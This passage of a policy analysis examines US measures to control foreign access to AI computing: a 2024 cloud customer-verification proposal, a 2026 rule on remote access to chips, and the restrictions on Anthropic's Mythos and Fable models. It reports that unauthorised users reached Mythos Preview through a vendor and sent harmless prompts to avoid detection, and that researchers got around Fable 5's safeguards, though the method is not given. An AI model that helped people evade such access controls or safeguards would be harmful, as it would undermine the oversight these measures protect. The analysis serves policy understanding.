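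The proposed rule had no minimum customer size. Egan and Heim would have checked a handful of very large customers, whereas Commerce would have required checks even on a foreign student with one small server. But companies would not have had to verify customers who appeared to be American, so a foreign customer could try to avoid verification by giving plausible American details. Commerce asked for comments on whether the required information was enough to distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

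Under the proposal, a cloud company had to report any transaction it knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A company counted as knowing if it was aware of a high probability of such a transaction or deliberately avoided the facts, so it could not escape the duty by declining to check its billing records. It had to identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run, but not the number of operations used or the model's purpose, although Commerce asked whether to require more information.

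Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, which could include a threshold for the number of computing operations. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose.

Reporting a training run would not have stopped it. The proposal would have let Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for all customers in a country, but only after an investigation had found a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues point out that the proposal gave cloud companies no explicit duty to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

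A cloud company could have applied for an exemption from the identification rules by showing that it followed good security practices against abuse. Commerce could also have exempted particular resellers or types of account. Companies that broke the rules would have faced civil or criminal penalties, with criminal penalties more likely for deliberate violations. Violations would have included failing to set up an identification programme, failing to certify it each year, and failing to report a training run that the company should have known about.

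### How the duty would pass down a chain

The Bureau of Industry and Security treated resellers in the United States as cloud companies. These resellers would have needed their own identification programmes, although they could have adopted their supplier's by agreement. Commerce could not regulate foreign resellers as easily, so it placed the duty on their American suppliers.

Suppose a US cloud company rents chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents some of them to a software firm in Jakarta. Under the proposal, the cloud company could do this only if the reseller ran an identification programme that met US standards. The reseller would verify the identities of the Jakarta firm and its owners and keep the records. If the firm started a reportable training run, the reseller would have to tell the cloud company, which would pass the report to the Commerce Department.

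Commerce could also demand a copy of the reseller's programme, which the cloud company would have to provide within ten days. If the cloud company received evidence that the reseller was not following its programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The reseller would then lose its supply for all its customers, so it would have a strong reason to comply even without US inspections.

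The cloud company might still have little idea whether a reseller's checks were honest. A written programme describes what a reseller is supposed to do, and Commerce had not decided whether to require audits. The cloud company also earns money from the reseller, so it may not look hard for evidence that would force it to end the contract.

The proposal also left unclear how far down a chain of resellers the duty would reach. If the Jakarta firm rented its chips to someone else, the Singapore reseller would have verified the firm but might know nothing about the new user. One passage of the proposal defined a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US cloud company, and another as someone with any cloud account. Under the narrower wording, the Jakarta firm would not be a foreign reseller, because its account is with the Singapore reseller, and it would have no clear duty to check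 its own customer. To cover longer chains, a final rule would have needed to require each reseller to impose the same duty on the next.

### Objections and replies

In 2021, during an earlier round of comments on Trump's order, some companies and groups told Commerce that identity checks would not work because skilled hackers know how to avoid them. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every small account, because a hacker who needs one server for a day can use a stolen identity, and no cloud company can afford to investigate every such customer in depth. A company that wants 38,000 chips for three months is much easier to investigate, since there are few like it and each spends enough to justify the work. Heim and colleagues focused on those large customers. They did not defend the broader checks, and noted that critics had called them ineffective against cyber threats, intrusive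 and bad for US competitiveness.

Even a large customer could use shell companies to hide its identity. Commerce proposed requiring details of beneficial owners, but a dishonest customer can name a false owner or arrange for several people to hold less than 25% each. Egan and Heim hoped such lies would be easier to detect under a US requirement, due to start in January 2024, that companies report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the remaining reports would not expose a shell company set up there. Egan and Heim also proposed government spot checks, which seem realistic if they cover only a few dozen customers.

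Most commenters in 2021 expected the checks to be expensive. There is some support for this from banking, where US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim's threshold would have avoided most of this cost by exempting nearly everyone. Commerce instead let each company design checks suited to its size and risks, and estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 US companies. The upper figure includes all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, most of which probably don't resell cloud services, so it is a poor guide to how many small businesses would have had to comply.

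Privacy objections concerned both who the customer was and what it was computing. Commerce decided not to require national identification numbers because commenters considered them too burdensome to verify, and it argued that collecting the rest of the data was compatible with privacy law. Heim and colleagues were less confident about Europe, where the courts had struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. They suggested that cloud companies could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some information with the US government. The customer's computing work is easier to protect, because chip-hours and network traffic can reveal a job's size and type without revealing its contents.

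Customers who disliked the identity checks could also move to foreign clouds. Commenters warned in 2021 that the power to restrict accounts could have this effect, and Commerce replied that it would weigh the competitive harm before using that power. Commerce did not address customers who might leave because of the identity checks. Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt matching rules and suggested that the United States could, as a last resort, withhold advanced chips from those that refused. That threat would work only while foreign clouds needed American chips, and it could encourage them to find other suppliers.

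Finally, a customer could stay below the threshold by dividing a large job among several cloud companies, much as bank customers divide large deposits. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult if the threshold were just above the number of operations current models need. A new generation usually needs about ten times as many as the last, so a developer would have to use more than ten cloud companies. The argument is weaker for smaller advances, because a developer that needed only twice the threshold could use three companies.

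A developer could also run the parts one after another, training a model for 30 days at one cloud company, then copying the partly trained model to another and continuing there. If it used 38,000 chips at each of three companies in turn, each company would count only about a third of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of use as well as the total. Each company would then notice that the customer had enough chips to reach the threshold in 90 days, even though the customer left after 30.

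Sharing records would give firmer proof, but competitors who exchange customer information may violate antitrust law. Egan and Heim proposed official guidance on what the law allows, and cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. These methods need a reliable identifier to match, so they would not connect accounts that a customer had opened under unrelated names. The same problem arises when people split model use across thousands of accounts.

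### What became of the rule

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce appears never to have issued a final version. The proposal therefore created no duty for cloud companies or their resellers.

The proposal's legal basis has also shrunk. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025), which had directed Commerce to require reports of AI training and to make US companies responsible for checks by their foreign resellers. Trump's 2021 order was still among the measures listed when he continued the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), and Commerce could still use it to write a rule on foreign customers. The rule might even cover some customers of resellers, because the 2021 order calls for verifying anyone who acts as a "sub-lessee" of a cloud service, but Commerce would have to defend that reading without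 the clearer language of Biden's order.

Congress has considered a different approach, the Remote Access Security Act. US export-control law was written mainly for transfers of goods, software and technology. The bill would extend it to foreigners' remote use of controlled items, such as renting advanced chips through a cloud service, so the Commerce Department could require a licence for such access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it also needs the Senate's approval, and its progress there is unclear.

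A licensing law would still need the identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024. A cloud company can't tell whether a customer needs a licence until it knows who the customer is and who owns it. If the customer is a reseller, the company has to know the same about the reseller's own customers.

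## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

The Commerce Department began licensing some remote access on 19 November 2026, before the Senate had acted on the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect that day as an interim final rule, which is binding while the public comments on it. A company may now need a US licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies identify their customers. The new rule indirectly pushes data centres to do the same, because a chip seller can't tell whether it needs a licence until it knows who will rent the chips.

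### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

The bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they could not buy. In October 2023, the bureau extended its controls to chips shipped to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered chips that such an entity would only rent.

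Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers, attributes this to new data centres that sold computing power to China. The lawyers think smugglers probably also took some of the chips into China, but few companies had reason to smuggle while renting appeared legal.

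Press reports linked the rule to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have broken the older controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions the recent discovery of Nvidia's B300 chips in a data centre that China Telecom used. The bureau justifies the rule more generally, arguing that anyone with enough computing power, wherever the chips are, can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

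### What triggers a licence

The licence applies to the chips rather than to the rental contract. An exporter needs one if it has "knowledge" that chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case.

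The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips never leave the building. The operator therefore needs a licence, whether or not it imported the chips itself.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that an operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

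### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of a chip's peak speed:

**TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation**

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The chip's faster 8-bit rate gives the same result, because each operation counts for half as many bits. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group. The National Law Review converts the threshold as follows.

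| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Four Nvidia racks, each with 72 B300 chips, exceed the rule's threshold, which is low compared with earlier ones. A customer with 758 H100s, working at the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, would need about 12 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's order required a report. The bureau wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which may explain why it set the threshold so far below what a leading developer would need.

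Because TPP measures speed rather than accumulated work, a developer can't stay under the threshold by ending its rental after a month. If it rented 38,000 chips from three data centres in turn, it would exceed the threshold at each one. But a brief rental also appears to count as much as a long one, so an operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese university for a weekend could need a licence.

Operators also can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among their own connected sites. The rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a physical or digital network so that they function as one. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators with no such link, and neither operator would exceed the threshold. A usage cap that each broker applies separately has the same weakness.

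The rule is less clear when several Chinese companies use the same data centre. If three unrelated companies each rent 300 H100s, each has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that the rule doesn't settle whether to add these figures up, so an operator that wants to be safe will have to add them.

The bureau also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, and now maintains that "for an entity" always included a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. This test can apply to a data centre far too small to reach 12 million TPP. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Meeting that condition is not enough under the new rule, because an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent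 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still be at more than six times the 12 million TPP threshold.

### Checking the customer's customer

To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, keep the records and be able to give them to the bureau. The checks must cover whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as covering control as well as ownership. On that reading, the checks could identify a customer whose Chinese backers had each taken only a small stake. The bureau wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

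If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes the seller knows of a restricted use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping. A seller that asks too few questions risks making an illegal sale, so it has a stronger reason to ask than the cloud companies had under the 2024 proposal.

The seller still relies on second-hand evidence. It must collect information about the data centre's checks, but may have no practical way to repeat them. A data centre could accept a false statement of ownership and pass it on in good faith.

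A seller that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will require one. Export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of US parts, but the bureau disallows that exemption for anyone in the supply chain who knows of the restricted use. They therefore cannot avoid the rule by building US chips into a foreign-made server.

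The rule also covers indirect access. If the Japanese data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a Chinese developer, the chips count towards the threshold. The preamble extends this to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres may have to rewrite their contracts to get information about such uses, and their customers may have to do the same with their own customers.

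The rule's use of "providing" models could be important for brokers. Suppose a Singapore firm runs an openly published model on rented chips and sells access through an API. If some of its customers are Chinese companies, the firm may be "providing" models to them under the rule, although the bureau may have meant only handing over a copy. On the broader reading, the data centre would need to estimate how much of the firm's capacity serves Chinese companies. Because the same chips serve all customers, only the firm's gateway would have the records needed for that estimate, and their accuracy would depend on how well the firm knew who held each access key.

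If a broker's model runs in the United States, the rule doesn't cover the chips it uses, because chips in a US data centre have not been exported, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia could try to rent them in Virginia instead. A 2024 proposal would have required the cloud company there to verify the customer's identity, but it was abandoned. Regulators would have closed more of the gap by adopting the proposal as well as the rule.

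### The exemption for recommendation systems

A data centre can provide unlimited computing power to a Chinese company for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or selects posts on a social network. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest existing products, services or content. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that systems designed or used to generate new content do not qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement to the bureau.

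The exemption covers a large commercial use that the bureau does not consider a comparable security threat, but it is difficult to verify that a workload qualifies. The same chips can run a recommender during the day and train a language model at night. Power use and network traffic don't normally show which model is running, so an operator that depends on the exemption has to inspect the customer's code or data, or take the customer's word.

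### Licences for five more countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It will decide applications case by case, taking into account each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved organisations.

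In the five named countries, companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The bureau can use these reports to track where chips go, but not who later rents them. A US company that runs a data centre in Malaysia can therefore import chips without this licence, but it still needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

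Commerce can add more countries to the list. It also threatens import restrictions or tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives governments a reason to police their own data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister had announced the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

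### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different conditions for different tiers of countries. The chip industry and allied governments protested, and the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is less than half that, although it applies to what a data centre provides to Chinese companies rather than to what a customer buys.

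The repeal also removes a control that would have required developers to get a licence before sending the weights of certain AI models abroad. This makes little difference to customers who use a model through an API, since they never receive the weights. The government may still restrict models, as it did in June with the separate directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the controls the bureau kept, including the worldwide one on foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. Without that control, the remote-access rule would have much less reach, because factories outside the United States make most advanced chips.

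### Limiting the data centre or limiting each customer

The rule's main advantage over access keys is that it can take effect before a data centre has the hardware. A seller that can't get satisfactory answers doesn't deliver the chips. Once the chips are running abroad, the US government depends on the operator to cut anyone off, and a dishonest operator can issue keys to whomever it likes. The government can threaten to withhold future chips, but the threat is weaker if the operator already has all the chips it needs.

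However, a licence is poorly suited to day-to-day control. A data centre's customers may change their use every hour, and the operator can't apply for a licence each time. With access keys, the operator can limit each customer's access to chips, end a rental at a set time and stop a suspicious job immediately.

Operators may need something like access keys to comply with the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that companies will have to find a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. An operator could do this with the same kind of hold that enforces an exact spending cap. Suppose Chinese companies are already using 700 of its H100s and one of them requests another 100. That would bring the total to about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold, so the operator's software would either refuse the request or grant only 57 chips to stay just below it. The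 operator would first have to identify each key holder's ultimate parent through the ownership check, then mark the key with it.

The rule starts at hundreds of chips, so it doesn't protect against misuse that needs only a few. Someone who wants a finished model to help with a cyberattack may need only a small part of one server. A token cap or a refusal to issue a key can stop that person.

### First reactions and the legal dispute

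John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called the rule an important step and said it showed that the United States was serious about closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. China's foreign ministry described the rule as economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in response.

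Early industry commentary came mostly from law firms that advise chip and cloud companies, and focused on compliance costs and the bureau's authority. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to control remote access. Congress has not passed that law, so a company could argue in court that the bureau is regulating a service under a statute that covers only exports. The bureau defends the rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls. Its case looks stronger for a new shipment of chips, which is plainly an export, than for chips that stay where they are while the operator changes customers.

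The reinterpretation of the 2023 rule is also contentious. The bureau advises companies that violated the rule to report themselves, even if they had understood it more narrowly. Some may have relied on the bureau's own advice that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals "contestable".

The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised Commerce the previous week for acting too late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments.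 Continued disagreement could affect how strictly the bureau reviews licence applications, because the rule lets it decide them case by case.

The public can comment until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing data centres need their licences. Morrison Foerster recommend that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power. The bureau could still change both, but companies have to comply with the current version in the meantime.

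## Limiting Anthropic's Mythos models to vetted users

Chip licences do little to stop a hacker who only wants help from a finished model, but the company that runs the model can refuse to give the hacker an access key. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to organisations it had vetted. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

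### Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find software flaws and show how to exploit them, so Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to repair their products before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but committed up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use.

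Partners could send requests directly to Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Foundry. Bedrock customers can normally get Anthropic's models by submitting a form, but for Mythos they first had to be admitted to Glasswing, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Microsoft gave priority to defensive security work, according to its *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026).

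Several weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that organisations had to meet the company's security requirements to gain access, and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was also due to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

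Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that US officials were concerned that Anthropic had admitted partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. How much reassurance a vetted list provides depends on the criteria used, and Anthropic and the government seem to have used different ones.

### OpenAI's tiers for cyber defenders

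OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, introduced in February 2026, was open to individuals as well as organisations from the start. It used automated identity checks to give security workers models that refused fewer of their requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most thoroughly vetted users would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to be more permissive. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria that it could increasingly automate.

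The programme has since become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for common defensive work and Red for more sensitive tasks such as testing a system by attacking it. OpenAI listed the following access on 30 November 2026.

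| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
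| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

After a customer is approved, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular employees or projects, and it must also be on for the request itself. Otherwise, the standard safeguards apply. This sets the scope of access more precisely than a list of permitted models does, because the same person can use the same model with different safeguards for different tasks.

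API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from a network address on an approved list. Like tying a key to a device, this stops a thief who copied the key, but it doesn't stop an employee from forwarding a friend's prompts.

OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak access, forwarding other people's requests or building it into products for outsiders. It allows intermediaries through a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco. These companies use the models in their own products and services, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access to the underlying model stays with the partner. For example, a water utility can have CrowdStrike search its systems for flaws without getting a key to the model.

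The partner thus serves customers as an intermediary without issuing them keys. This removes the risk that a customer will share or resell a key, but makes the customer depend on the partner's staff and prices. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access through other companies' platforms, where it has less visibility into users. It does allow some such access through Bedrock, which carries Daybreak versions of the GPT-5.6 models.

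### The contractor incident

About two weeks after Glasswing launched, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The users had reportedly got in through the computing environment of an outside vendor, one of a small number that help Anthropic develop its models. Anthropic had so far found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

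Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* retells Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. According to this account, a contractor's employee who had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's services found the model with the help of information from an earlier breach at another company, then let colleagues use it. The group reportedly asked only for harmless things, such as simple websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

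If this account is right, the group reached the model without going through Glasswing's vetting, so nobody had to pose as a Glasswing partner. The control that failed was the limit on what each person could access, since someone with permission to do one job for Anthropic could also reach a model that the job didn't require. Keeping the model's location private was no substitute for checking at each request whether the person was entitled to use that model.

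A separate login for each person, checked against a short list of people approved for Mythos, would have had a better chance of working than a shorter expiry time or a filter for dangerous prompts. Anthropic would also have known exactly whose access to revoke. A shorter expiry time would not have helped much, because the employee could presumably have renewed their legitimate access. A filter would not have helped much either, because the group reportedly sent no dangerous prompts.

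### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, though Anthropic planned to open it to more vetted users soon. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

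Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Commerce had regularly sent such letters to companies that sold chips and chip-making equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

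Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

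Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), showed that weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but its results are specific enough for others to check. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

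### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic later said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". By midnight, it had disabled both models worldwide. Reuters reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, so Anthropic had good reason to block too many people rather than too few.

A company can ask the users of its own website for identity documents if it has time, but it has much more difficulty checking people who reach its model through another company's software. The National Law Review warned companies that the order could apply to any internal tool, automated agent or customer product that sent requests to Fable 5. Suppose an American software firm has built the model into a sales-tracking program. When an employee in Toronto asks the program for a summary, the firm's server in Ohio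 sends the request to Anthropic. Anthropic receives it from an American company at an American address and cannot tell that a Canadian will read the answer.

Customers could also lose track of which model they were using. A program may call a model by an alias that points to the latest version, or switch automatically to a second model when the first is busy. The National Law Review therefore advised companies to search for such aliases and automatic switches, ask their vendors whether they could still be sending requests to the suspended models, and keep records of when access ended.

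Anthropic's shutdown made some of this work unnecessary, because a request to a disabled model fails no matter who sends it. Cutting off only some users would have required all of it. But the shutdown also cut off people the government did not want to exclude. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

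### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. His second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations named in an annex. According to Semafor, the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce had considered the risk that someone would divert the model and judged the safeguards adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

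The second letter was far easier to comply with than the first because Anthropic no longer had to know the citizenship of each person sending a request, only whether the request came from an organisation on the list. Anthropic can check this by giving each organisation an ordinary key, provided the organisation keeps its key private.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request and described the arrangement as short-term. Within three months of Glasswing's launch, officials were coming to expect other companies to restrict access as Anthropic had done voluntarily.

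Commerce dropped the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, with access through the cloud platforms to follow as quickly as possible. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments, which included giving the government earlier access to future models and telling it promptly about serious ways around the safeguards. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but wrongly flagged routine programming requests more often.

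Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about access for the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. This may be why S&P Global (2026) wrote in July that the government had "partially reversed" the restriction, whereas Anthropic described the controls as lifted.

### Whether identity records would have allowed a narrower cut-off

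Broker-issued keys would have solved Anthropic's problem for some customers, but only with records that brokers don't normally keep. A broker that had verified each customer and attached the result to the customer's key could have blocked the foreign customers without cutting off the rest.

The first difficulty is deciding what to record about each user. A cautious broker would have needed their citizenship, immigration status and current location. Citizenship alone is not enough because the export rules don't treat every non-citizen as foreign. A French citizen with permanent residence in the United States counts as a US person, but one there on a temporary work visa usually does not. For a company, the test is where it is incorporated. Location matters because the letter also covered sending the models out of the country, so the broker might have blocked an American working in Paris too.

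None of the customer checks described so far would have produced this information. A phone number and a matching billing address suggest where someone lives, but not whether they have permanent residence. The abandoned 2024 rule for cloud companies would have come closer, but it exempted customers who appeared to be American, and those are the people for whom a broker would have needed proof in June.

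The broker would also have had to link each request to a person. A key issued to a company of 5,000 employees identifies only the company. If each employee had a separate login, the broker could have asked the company which of them were US persons. US employers already record a new employee's citizenship or immigration status, so a large company could probably have compiled a list within days. It could not have done so between 5:21 p.m. and midnight, so the broker would have needed the information in its records already.

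A customer that sells its own product adds another group of users to check. The sales-tracking firm would have had to verify its users, attach a trustworthy status to each request, and require any business that resold its product to do the same. Automated agents raise a further problem because they may run with nobody at the keyboard. The broker could treat an agent as foreign if any foreign person can read its output, but it would need to know who has access to that output.

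With all this in place, the cut-off would have been easy. A gateway that forwards every request could have rejected requests without a verified US status as soon as the order arrived. A broker that had issued signed tokens would have had to cancel them or wait for them to expire. Unless the broker cancelled it, a 12-hour token signed at 5 p.m. would have worked until 5 the next morning.

Errors would still have mattered. If a million users had been accepted as US persons and 1% of them had lied or borrowed someone's login, the provider would have been giving 10,000 foreigners access in violation of the order. Better keys can't settle the legal question of whether a regulator would tolerate that. An order would have to allow for reasonable mistakes, much as the 2024 proposal required only a "reasonable belief" about who a customer was.

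The inference is therefore strongest for Mythos 5. It had few users, all at organisations that Anthropic had chosen, so verifying each employee in advance would have been a modest burden. For Fable 5, advance verification would have meant collecting immigration records from a vast number of ordinary people in case the government later asked for them. A provider could reasonably prefer an occasional shutdown. It could also make verification optional, so that customers that could not tolerate an interruption, such as a hospital or a bank, could avoid one.

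### Is access to a model an export?

The legal argument depends on the meaning of "release". Under US export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is deemed to have exported it to that person's country. For example, an engineer may need a licence to show secret chip designs to a foreign colleague in California. Commerce applied the same idea to a person who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the reply.

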